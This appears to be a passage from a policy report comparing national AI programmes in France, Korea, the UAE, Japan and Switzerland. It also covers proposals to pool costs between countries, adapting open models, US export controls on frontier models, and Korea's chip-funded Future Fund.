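Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as selective fallback. Japan stays integrated in global supply chains and pays for enough domestic models and computing to have something to use if foreign suppliers fail. A fallback model can be a year behind and still be adequate. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had already built Japanese-language models, Sarashina and PLaMo, so the programme did not have to start from nothing.

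The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in April 2026 that Japan and the UAE together accounted for over two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment worldwide. Its figure for Japan probably covers data centres, chips and much else, because Japan's trillion-yen programme would be a small part of any total that included the UAE's $148 billion. Japan's largest technology investor, SoftBank, also spends heavily abroad. It led OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025, which was more than six times the size of the whole Japanese programme.

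The new company's model has no score that can be compared with Korea's. Artificial Analysis' October ranking put Large 4 first outside the United States and China, so no Japanese model then on the index scored above 38. Japan's programme is therefore a useful precedent for arranging the funding, but no one will be able to judge its results for some time.

### Switzerland: Apertus

Three public institutions built Switzerland's model, Apertus (Latin for "open"): the technical universities EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus* describes the whole development process as open, including the design, weights, training data and recipes. Apertus 1.5 followed in 2026.

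Swiss taxpayers fund Apertus through the universities' ordinary budgets and Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano that scientists in many fields share. Alps has about 10,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with a GPU roughly comparable to an H100. Much of the money would have been spent on researchers and the machine anyway, so the cost of Apertus can't be fairly compared with Mistral's funding rounds. Apertus needed less new money from investors or ministries than any other national model in this comparison.

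The low price doesn't mean that the computation was small. The largest 2025 version has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly six times as many as Motif 3's pre-training. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* has no index score for it, and early users were harsh. Some called it "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

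Motif 3's design explains part of the difference. The model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it can store more knowledge for less computation. Motif also had nearly a year longer to learn from other people's work, and it put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning. The Swiss team accepted limits that most developers don't. It wanted to disclose exactly what its model was trained on and to comply with data protection rules and the European AI Act, so it had to leave out material that others use freely.

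EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* states a long-term goal of building sovereign AI infrastructure that researchers, public institutions and companies can inspect and adapt, as an open alternative to proprietary commercial systems. The Swiss team never aimed for the frontier, and by its own standard Apertus has done reasonably well. It passed four million downloads in its first year and has found real uses, though the number of users is certainly much lower because the same machines often download the file repeatedly. Ibrahim finds that version 1.5 is closing the gap with its rivals but still struggles to compete because it is weak on important tasks.

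For a hospital or court that must explain where its software comes from, a weaker model with known training data may be the better choice. But such users are a small part of the market, and many could now choose K2 Horizon, which is meant to be just as open and probably performs better.

### What the scores follow

| Country and model | Who pays | Money | Compute used for the model | Index score | Share of Kimi K3's score |
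|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Mistral Large 4 | Investors, banks, customers | At least €5.6bn raised since 2024, including €3bn in the latest round | 3,800 Blackwell GPUs | 38 (October) | 86% |
| Korea, Motif 3 | Investors and the state | About $17m from investors, plus state grants and borrowed GPUs | 768 Blackwell GPUs | 47 (August) | 82% |
| UAE, K2 Horizon 375B | The state | About $148bn reportedly invested in AI of all kinds | Not announced | 31 (October) | 70% |
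| Japan, new company's model | The state and companies | About ¥1tn ($6.4bn) planned over five years | Not announced | None | – |
| Switzerland, Apertus | Public universities | Ordinary research budgets | Part of the Alps supercomputer | None | – |

Funding is a poor predictor of the ranking. The UAE has by far the most capital but scores lower than France or Korea. Motif came within four percentage points of Mistral, which had raised more than a hundred times as much from investors even before its latest round. Mistral also has more to pay for than Motif, including data centres, sales staff and support in 20 countries, which the index does not measure.

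Compute explains these models' scores only a little better than spending does. Mistral used five times as many GPUs as Motif and scored slightly higher, while Apertus used more computation than Motif 3 and scored much lower. Compute probably explains most of the gap between all these models and those of the American leaders, who have hundreds of times as much. It explains little of the followers' ranking, because they can all copy the same published methods and some copy them better than others.

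That suggests skill matters a lot, though no one has a good measure of it. Mistral's founders had trained large models before starting the company, the UAE's institute recruited in Silicon Valley and Paris, and Motif's chief executive had already led an AI team. The Swiss universities also have excellent researchers, but fewer of them had built commercial models, and their careers depend more on publications than on benchmark scores.

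Each developer's aim fits its results best. Motif entered a competition that counted benchmark scores and built one large model that did well on them. Mistral wants to sell to companies and focused on cybersecurity, finance and law. The UAE's institute trained six models of very different sizes at once and got its best results, relative to rivals, with the small ones. Switzerland aimed for openness and achieved it. This is only an impression from a few cases, and the aims are easier to see now that the results are known. Still, a government that judged all of these models by the Intelligence Index alone would misjudge at least two of them.

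None of these cases suggests that a mid-sized country can match the frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Large 4 came out after they wrote, but it does little to change that conclusion, since its score on the current index is 55% of the best Chinese model's. It does suggest that a company with a few thousand GPUs and experienced staff can get within reach of the leading open models and find paying customers.

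Mistral's next large model will be the better test for Korea. If Mistral spent the entire €3 billion on GPUs at the $100,000 each that Naver is paying, it would get about 35,000, equivalent to about 77,000 H100s. That is close to the 88,000 in Korea's planned cluster. Mistral will have to spend some of the money on other things, but it also has revenue and a data centre near Paris. Korea's chips may not all be running until late 2028, so Mistral will probably be first to show what a budget of this size can buy.

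## Sharing the cost between countries

Neither Korea's $3.5 billion nor Mistral's €3 billion would pay for a year of a leading developer's research, so several writers have proposed that mid-sized countries combine their money. In 2025 the thirteen countries that follow the United States and China in Stanford HAI's ranking, from Britain ($5.9 billion) to Sweden ($0.97 billion), together attracted $37.5 billion of private AI investment. That is 13% of the US figure, and less than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round that year. The share is shrinking, as the thirteen countries behind the two leaders over the whole period since 2013 (a slightly different list) drew 23% as much as the United States.

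Governments can pool their public budgets, but not that money, which belongs to investors who have already chosen their companies. Together, Korea's frontier project, Japan's five-year programme ($6.4 billion) and the shared AI computing centres planned by the EU and its members (up to €10 billion, or $11.5 billion, in public money) come to at most about $21 billion, or $4.3 billion a year over five years. Anthropic spent more than twice that yearly amount on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

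The pool would still shorten the lag. By the lag formula, if software improves tenfold a year, a developer with $4.3 billion a year would trail Anthropic by five or six months, compared with about eleven months for Korea's planned cluster. This estimate overstates the pool's benefit because it assumes that every dollar pays for one developer's research compute.

### Who would own a joint model

The proposals differ most over whether the United States should take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led public-private partnership with allies, including Korea. Governments would share the cost with American technology companies and large investors. They would commit in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, build one cluster in the United States and train a pilot model on it before deciding whether to pay for a bigger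 one. Users in member countries would reach the model through a central online service, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights, adapt them and sell access at home.

Belfield models this on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies through one lead contractor and many subcontractors. Partners are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, and the tier affects how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get their aircraft. He expects the American government to make the decisions in an AI version too, after informing or consulting the other countries, which could object or leave.

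This would give Korea access to a frontier model but little independence. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models worldwide, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). A partner that held the weights in its own country would be harder to cut off than an ordinary customer, but the US government would still decide who got the next version. Belfield himself considers the allied project less feasible than a private or purely American one.

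*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint AI project without the United States. Its 29 authors include the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Kyung Ryul Park of KAIST, a Korean technology university. Members would contribute money, computing, data or staff, and their rights to use the model could grow with their contributions, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The founders would decide later whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. The project would have a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, and would avoid foreign-owned computing as far as possible.

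They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. The five-year pool of $21 billion would buy one such cluster and leave almost nothing to run it. They answer that a partnership can save money by betting on new methods, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left long ago for American laboratories, and a joint project would have to persuade them to move back.

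Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that competing with the leaders on their own terms would take about $500 billion over four years. Leicht thinks middle powers should usually concentrate on using AI, and he writes that readers may take the essay as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | $275–300bn |
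| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industry on side | $80bn |
| Staff, including about 3,000 technical employees | $65bn |
| Buying roughly half of the members' existing AI sector | $25bn |
| Renting computing until the data centres open | $25bn |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |

Member governments would pay most of the early costs and own shares in a company run like a private laboratory. A country that left early would lose its shares. The chips would go wherever members could find electricity quickly, such as Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and France. Governments and high-security companies would be the first customers, and countries outside the coalition could pay for guaranteed access but would not get a vote.

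Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. For them, $125 billion a year would be roughly 0.5% of combined GDP, not much more than the 0.37% of GDP that Korea's government budgeted for AI of all kinds in 2026. They could therefore afford it in principle, but Leicht doesn't expect any cabinet to approve that much for a speculative technical bet. In an interview that Reed summarises, Leicht added that the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

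He also rejects the cheaper goal of staying a few months behind. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best American models, followers will not be able to see or copy the frontier, and if it doesn't, buying those models is cheaper. This leaves out the cases in between, such as when Fable 5 was temporarily off sale. A national model six months behind would have kept ministries and hospitals working until it returned. His argument is much stronger for cyber defence, where a country with a weaker model may lose.

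Governments have so far agreed on less than any of these writers propose. ECFR's *Capability club* called in February for an EU-led group, including Korea, to share development costs. In the autumn, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, urged like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). By then, twenty countries and the EU had signed a joint statement calling for controls on frontier models, but it did not commit any of them to building one.

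### Europe's shared computing centres

The EU has gone furthest in sharing public money, though it is buying computing power rather than a model. Belfield notes that in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion over five to seven years for AI research inspired by CERN. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres backed by at most a tenth of that amount in public money. Leicht cites the gigafactories and the Commission's frontier AI initiative as good ideas that Brussels diluted until they were no longer ambitious.

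Consortia of companies, public bodies and investors will build and own the centres. Eighteen member states and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, will jointly buy computing time on them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The EU will pay up to €500 million for each of four smaller sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones. National governments will match that, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion of private money. In the first phase, the EU's share is only €1 billion for all seven sites, which is probably the sum Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*.

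Each smaller site must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre and then triple that number, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The larger sites must reach four times the existing centre's number. If the benchmark is Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 GPUs, the seven finished sites would hold around 576,000 chips. The planned €30 billion would cover about $60,000 per chip, close to what Mistral borrowed for each of its Blackwell chips but well below the price of the newest chips.

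Companies, universities and public authorities will all share this capacity, so no single developer can count on much of it. Some bidders also plan to spread the chips across several sites. A Nordic and Baltic consortium that includes Nokia wants to link existing sites across the region, according to ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium*. Linked sites suit researchers and firms running finished models better than developers training frontier models. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across scattered computers took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

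The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission once aimed to choose the sites by the end of 2025. Its call for bids was to close on 12 November 2026, but it moved the deadline for the larger sites to 3 December and then to 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). Bidders for the smaller sites have until 4 February 2027. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that member states had asked for the extra time to arrange their finances (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). She added that national parliaments had to make decisions according to their own budget calendars (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, 2026).

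Virkkunen hopes to start the projects within a year. The centres have up to 18 months from signature to open, so some may not be running until 2029. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and on the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026, which is now due in 2027 according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

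### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Companies have moved faster. In April 2026, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha disclosed a plan to combine, and in September they signed the agreement, subject to regulators' approval. The combined company keeps Cohere's name and has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, agreed to invest €500 million and supply computing from its German cloud business.

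The deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha looks more like a takeover than a merger of equals. Cohere had $240 million of annual recurring revenue in 2025, while Aleph Alpha reported less than €1 million of revenue in 2023 and had already given up developing frontier models. Cohere mostly gains a German base, German customers and Schwarz's money. In return, Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both Canada and Germany and offered "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

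In October Cohere announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion), led by the German retail group Schwarz, with the Canadian government and Nvidia also investing (Cohere, 2026). If the round reaches its target, it will exceed both Mistral's €3 billion and the state money for Korea's frontier project. The Canadian government, Schwarz and the other investors will then be sharing the cost of one developer without a treaty. But Cohere sells to banks, governments and other regulated users, so it has less reason than a national frontier project to try to build the world's best model.

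### What pooling would gain and cost

Countries can save money by developing a model together because the cost of development doesn't depend on how many countries use the model. The cost of running it, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, grows with its users. Ten countries that each develop a similar model pay ten times for much the same result. Since experiments cost more than the final training run, members would save most by sharing research results, including those from failed experiments, and comparatively little by sharing one big training run.

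Sharing the cost also reduces each country's loss if a model fails. But a joint laboratory would replace several attempts with one. In Korea's competition, the model with the best benchmark score came from a start-up with about 25 employees, which a committee of governments would probably not have picked.

A coalition would also have more bargaining power with suppliers. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries join, memory chips unless Washington lets Nvidia keep selling to them. Korea's memory makers would make it a valuable member, but it would also have a lot to lose, since it relies on their sales for tax revenue and on the United States for its defence. For that reason, Leicht doubts that Korea would reliably join.

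The threat would be necessary because countries that pool resources would still depend on American chips. Even the EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for its gigafactories. A single project that openly set out to match American models would be an easier target for export controls than a dozen small national projects.

Existing national companies are another obstacle. Leicht would buy the useful parts of them and drop their brands, and he meant his $25 billion to cover about half the sector. By the autumn, investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, and Cohere was raising money at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Buying those two alone would now cost about twice his figure. Private money crosses borders more easily than government plans do, as when Samsung led Mistral's funding round.

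Security gets harder with each country that joins. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping foreign states would take stricter vetting and sealed workplaces, which would put off many researchers. The members could avoid most of this by publishing the model's weights, but then countries that had paid nothing would get the model too.

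Pooling shortens Korea's lag by about six months in the formula, but slow decisions could cancel that benefit. If joint decisions on chips and training runs take six months longer than national ones each time, the pooled model would be no closer to the frontier than one Korea built alone.

### Airbus and the Europa rocket

Supporters of a joint model often cite Airbus. In the 1960s, European manufacturers could not compete with the American aircraft companies on their own, so French, German and British firms combined their work, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*. Governments lent the money to develop the aircraft, and factories in each country made different parts. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

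Airbus shows that partners can divide the work if one organisation controls the design and sells the product. It also shows that a joint project can rely on American components, since its first airliner, the A300, flew with General Electric engines. General Electric wanted the sales, much as Nvidia does now, and the US government didn't stop it. But Airbus had about thirty years to catch up in an industry where a good design sells for decades, while an AI model can be overtaken within weeks.

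The Europa rocket, developed in the same period by many of the same countries, failed. Britain built the first stage, France the second, Germany the third and Italy the test satellite. Each government ran its own part, and nobody had enough authority over the whole vehicle. The British stage worked well, but no Europa rocket put a satellite into orbit, and the partners cancelled the programme in 1973. They then let France lead and pay for most of a new rocket, Ariane, which succeeded on its first flight in 1979.

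Ariane is the most useful precedent for a joint AI model because its partners changed the management but kept sharing the costs. Leicht's single company and the operational autonomy that Abecassis and colleagues recommend both follow that pattern. Both would also require a country willing to pay the largest share and partners willing to let it lead. France and Japan are obvious candidates, but for now both are backing their own companies.

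## Adapting open models, buying access and using bargaining power

A country that can't find partners, or doesn't want to follow one, can stop competing at the frontier and get useful AI in other ways. It can adapt models that others publish, train specialised models, pay for access to the best American models, or bargain with something the AI industry needs from it. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough prices for what a state with little AI industry of its own could buy.

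| What the country pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open model adapted to a national language or a priority field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

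Suppose Korea spent $200 million on data centres, adapted ten models at $5 million each and paid $30 million a year for testing. Over five years this would cost $400 million, about a ninth of the state money for the frontier AI project. Korea might need more, because it has more people and companies to serve than most of the states the estimates are meant for.

Britain has chosen roughly this mix. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030, and it tests other countries' models at its AI Security Institute. A group of British firms is also building an open-weight national model on a public supercomputer. British users still lost access when Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026.

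### Adapting open-weight models

A team adapting an open model to Korean statutes and official letters can keep the original weights fixed and train only a small addition to them. A typical table of weights might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The team can adjust it with two tables of 4,096 by 16, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. This saves a lot of memory and computing, but the model learns less new knowledge than it would from full retraining.

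Adapting an open model is not always much cheaper than training one from scratch. Motif spent about $15 million on compute for Motif 3, only a few times the price of adaptation. The main benefit of adaptation is that a country can start from a far larger model than it could afford to train.

Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. It described Composer 2 as comparable to the top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost, and disclosed only later that it had started from a Chinese model, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The comparison is Anysphere's own, but the product was good enough to sell to professional programmers.

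Whoever downloads a model decides where it runs, who sees the data and when to change the model, and no foreign government can switch it off. But the licence may limit resale, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The work of adapting the model also has to be repeated, because an addition trained for one model does not fit its successor.

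Besides the weights, a country needs enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3 runs best on 64 or more AI chips, so at the $100,000 per GPU that Naver is paying, the hardware for a single copy costs about $6.4 million. A ministry with many users would need several copies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B runs on a good laptop and may well be enough for drafting letters.

Many American companies have already chosen open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs users to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure isn't a market share, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly people shopping around, and it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Price is a large part of the appeal, since American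 models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

### Chinese limits and American pressure

Most of the best open models are Chinese, and China may restrict the export of some of them. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-restricted technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of some models, including the weights. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the rule would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam gives a third threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, and treats the use of important data as a separate trigger. If he is right, the rule would cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, whatever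 data it was trained on.

Technology already in the public domain, including openly released models, is exempt from China's proposed export controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). It is less clear whether publishing a new model for the first time would count as an export. The Chinese government has promised quick procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. The rules were still a proposal on 3 December, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the commerce ministry since 16 October, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

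The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. Bae Kyung-hoon, Korea's science minister, had warned of this in July. The proposal threatens Korea's access to the largest future models much more than its access to small ones. A 27-billion-parameter model is far below the size threshold, and a Korean agency that has already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it.

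US lawmakers are also discouraging the use of Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

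These recommendations are not law and do not apply to Korean ministries. But a Korean company that supplies the US government might have to keep Chinese models out of that work, and might find it simpler to avoid them in its other departments too. Companies can also change course before any law passes. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August.

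An outright American ban is less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech because anyone can download the models. He and another analyst expect rules on government purchasing to work better.

The security case against Chinese models is weaker than the commercial one. The two chairmen warned that ordinary evaluations might miss hidden problems. Uren finds this warning vague and points out that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect. DoorDash, a food delivery company that uses several Chinese models, treats everything they produce as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files. A Korean ministry could take the same precautions.

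Korea also has more choice than it did in the summer. Amazon's open model is about as strong as June's Claude Fable 5, and Mistral's Large 4 and the UAE's K2 Horizon are weaker alternatives from other countries. Adopting an American open model would end Washington's objections, but Korea would then rely on Washington to allow the next one.

### Specialised models

Korea could focus its own training on smaller models for factories, robots and public services. Bae defends such models on cost, speed and security. A small model needs fewer chips for each request. It can run inside the machine it controls, so a robot that must stop within a fraction of a second doesn't have to wait for a distant server. Factories can also keep their production data on site. However, a specialised model built on someone else's open model inherits whatever that model's developer put into it, so the security argument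 is strongest for models that Korean teams train themselves.

Korean industry is willing to spend heavily on AI. Hyundai Motor Group plans a 9 trillion won data centre at Saemangeum, on the south-western coast, to train self-driving software and teach robots in simulated environments, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor advances $6.3 bil. AI hub in Saemangeum*. The centre will cost nearly twice the state's funding for the frontier AI project. Construction should begin in March 2027 and full operation in early 2030, by which time the leading models will have changed many times.

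Specialists are in danger if general-purpose models learn to do the same job, which investors seem to expect. AI service and application developers received 54.3% of the money invested in Korean AI start-ups in 2025 but 21% in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI startup funding boom benefits select few* (2026). The share going to chip and model developers rose from 25.6% to 60.2%. A few very large deals distort these shares, since three companies took more than half of the money in 2026. Industry officials quoted in the article still blame the shift on general-purpose models, which can now build in minutes what a small software company used to sell.

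Specialists are probably safer from competition with general-purpose developers in robotics and manufacturing than in office software. A general-purpose developer can find millions of spreadsheets on the web, but very few records of how a particular Korean welding line fails. A specialist with such records has something to sell even if it adapts someone else's model.

### Buying access from American developers

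A country that buys access needs no chips or training team and can use the best model on sale as soon as it is released, but its costs depend on use. At the summer price of $3.15 for a complex task on Claude Fable 5, the frontier AI project's $3.5 billion would pay for about 1.1 billion tasks, or 21 for each person in Korea. Using the best model for everything would therefore be expensive, but most work doesn't need it.

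OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) recommends that Korea develop its own technology in fields tied to national security and work with frontier developers in other fields. Samsung and SK had already joined Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build AI infrastructure. The plan included adding data centres in Korea and raising memory production to 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month (silicon discs on which factories begin making chips).

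The proposal suits OpenAI, which would keep most of the commercial market. Because cyber defence is a national security field, the proposal would leave Korea to handle it alone. But this is where Korea most wants help, and in 2026 Korean officials turned to an American developer to get it.

### What happened to Korea's access to Mythos

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations. They joined through its Project Glasswing programme to find and repair weaknesses in software. Korea's science ministry announced on 3 June that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had joined, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly among the companies added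 at about the same time.

They lost access nine days later, on 12 June, when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two days later the Korean government was still trying to find out what had happened, as 최 (2026) reported in *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"*.

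The Korean company SK Telecom may have been part of the reason for the order. WIRED reported that American officials had worried about its alleged ties to China and that the White House had told Anthropic to cut the company off, which Anthropic did at once. Amazon and other companies then reported ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House lost confidence in Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom denies any ties to China, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly*. Its parent group does a lot of business in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned at the time that almost everything publicly known about the order was second-hand.

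On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos controls. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned to foreign customers the next day with tighter safeguards. While the restrictions were in force, on 17 June, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul to build partnerships with Korean companies and researchers. Its customers in Korea went without its best public model for 19 days.

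For most companies, 19 days without one model is an inconvenience, but the legal precedent matters more. The Commerce Department had never before treated access to a running AI model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Hoefer points out that the US is making its rules through individual orders rather than a public process with published criteria. A Korean bank therefore can't know what would trigger the next order or write a useful contract clause about it.

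A second American supplier would help less than it seems. On the day of the partial exemption, another American developer, at the government's request, released its new models only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model run domestically as a fallback. They also want governments to negotiate assurances like those countries seek for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

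Promises of access may not be enough. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

### Memory chips as bargaining power

Korea is the main source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the American developers need. HBM is made of DRAM chips stacked in layers and placed next to an AI processor so that data reach it faster. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that after the June order, Koreans called for the government to use the country's place in the chip supply chain as leverage.

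The episode is discouraging on this point, because American officials singled out SK Telecom even though it belongs to the same group as SK hynix, one of the world's main HBM suppliers. But the episode is only weak evidence of what an open threat would achieve.

Carrying out such a threat would be expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of 57.2 trillion won and SK hynix 37.6 trillion, according to The Korea Herald's *Chip boom sparks debate over tax windfall, profit sharing*. Every four and a half days, the two companies together earned as much as the state's entire contribution to the frontier AI project. Much of that profit comes from the American AI boom. The American company Micron also makes HBM and would welcome the orders. Stopping deliveries would delay the leaders, but Korea might permanently lose customers.

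Korea's memory chips are more useful as part of a bargain. Korea could ask for written guarantees of model access in return for long-term supply while American companies are short of memory and willing to negotiate. The Korean chipmakers would have to agree, since they own the chips. An American developer can promise only what its government permits, so a reliable guarantee would also need the US government's agreement.

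### The Future Fund

Korea's surest gain from its memory chips is tax revenue. National tax revenue had been between 340 and 370 trillion won a year, and officials expected at least 415 trillion in 2026. The government decided to put much of the extra into a new Future Fund, and in September it proposed 162.3 trillion won ($122 billion). After the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, the fund's expected starting size rose to 201.5 trillion won ($152 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

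The fund has two main sources, which are easy to confuse:

- **Windfall revenue, 158.5 trillion won.** The government takes the average growth of tax revenue over the past ten years as the normal trend. If the trend pointed to 400 trillion won for the coming year and officials forecast 550 trillion, they would put 150 trillion in the fund.
- **Excess revenue, 39.2 trillion won.** This is tax that comes in above the official forecast.

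If revenue later falls below the trend, the government can move money back from the fund to the ordinary budget, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (2026).

The fund is large enough to transform the frontier AI project, but besides AI it covers seven other technologies, such as small nuclear reactors and quantum computing, and purposes including support for young people, regional development and education. Even the whole fund would not keep Korea level with the leaders for long. If the project's budget grew 3.5-fold a year from 4.7 trillion won, about as fast as the cost of training frontier models, its fourth year alone would cost 201.5 trillion won.

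Nearly four-fifths of the fund is windfall tax revenue that Korea has forecast but not yet collected. Tax revenue exceeded projections by 50 to 60 trillion won in both 2021 and 2022, then fell short by 87 trillion over the next two years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to stash chip tax windfall in new fund*. A shortfall of that size would wipe out more than half of the expected windfall. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the windfalls may disappear from 2029.

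A fall in chip demand would therefore reduce the money coming into the fund, and the government would want to take some out to pay for schools, pensions and other ordinary spending. The budget ministry describes the fund as a reserve that absorbs extra revenue in good years and invests it in bad years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Future Fund 'fiscal paradigm shift' for strategic investment*. But officials also see the next two or three years as the critical time to invest, and money spent during the boom will not be available in a slump.

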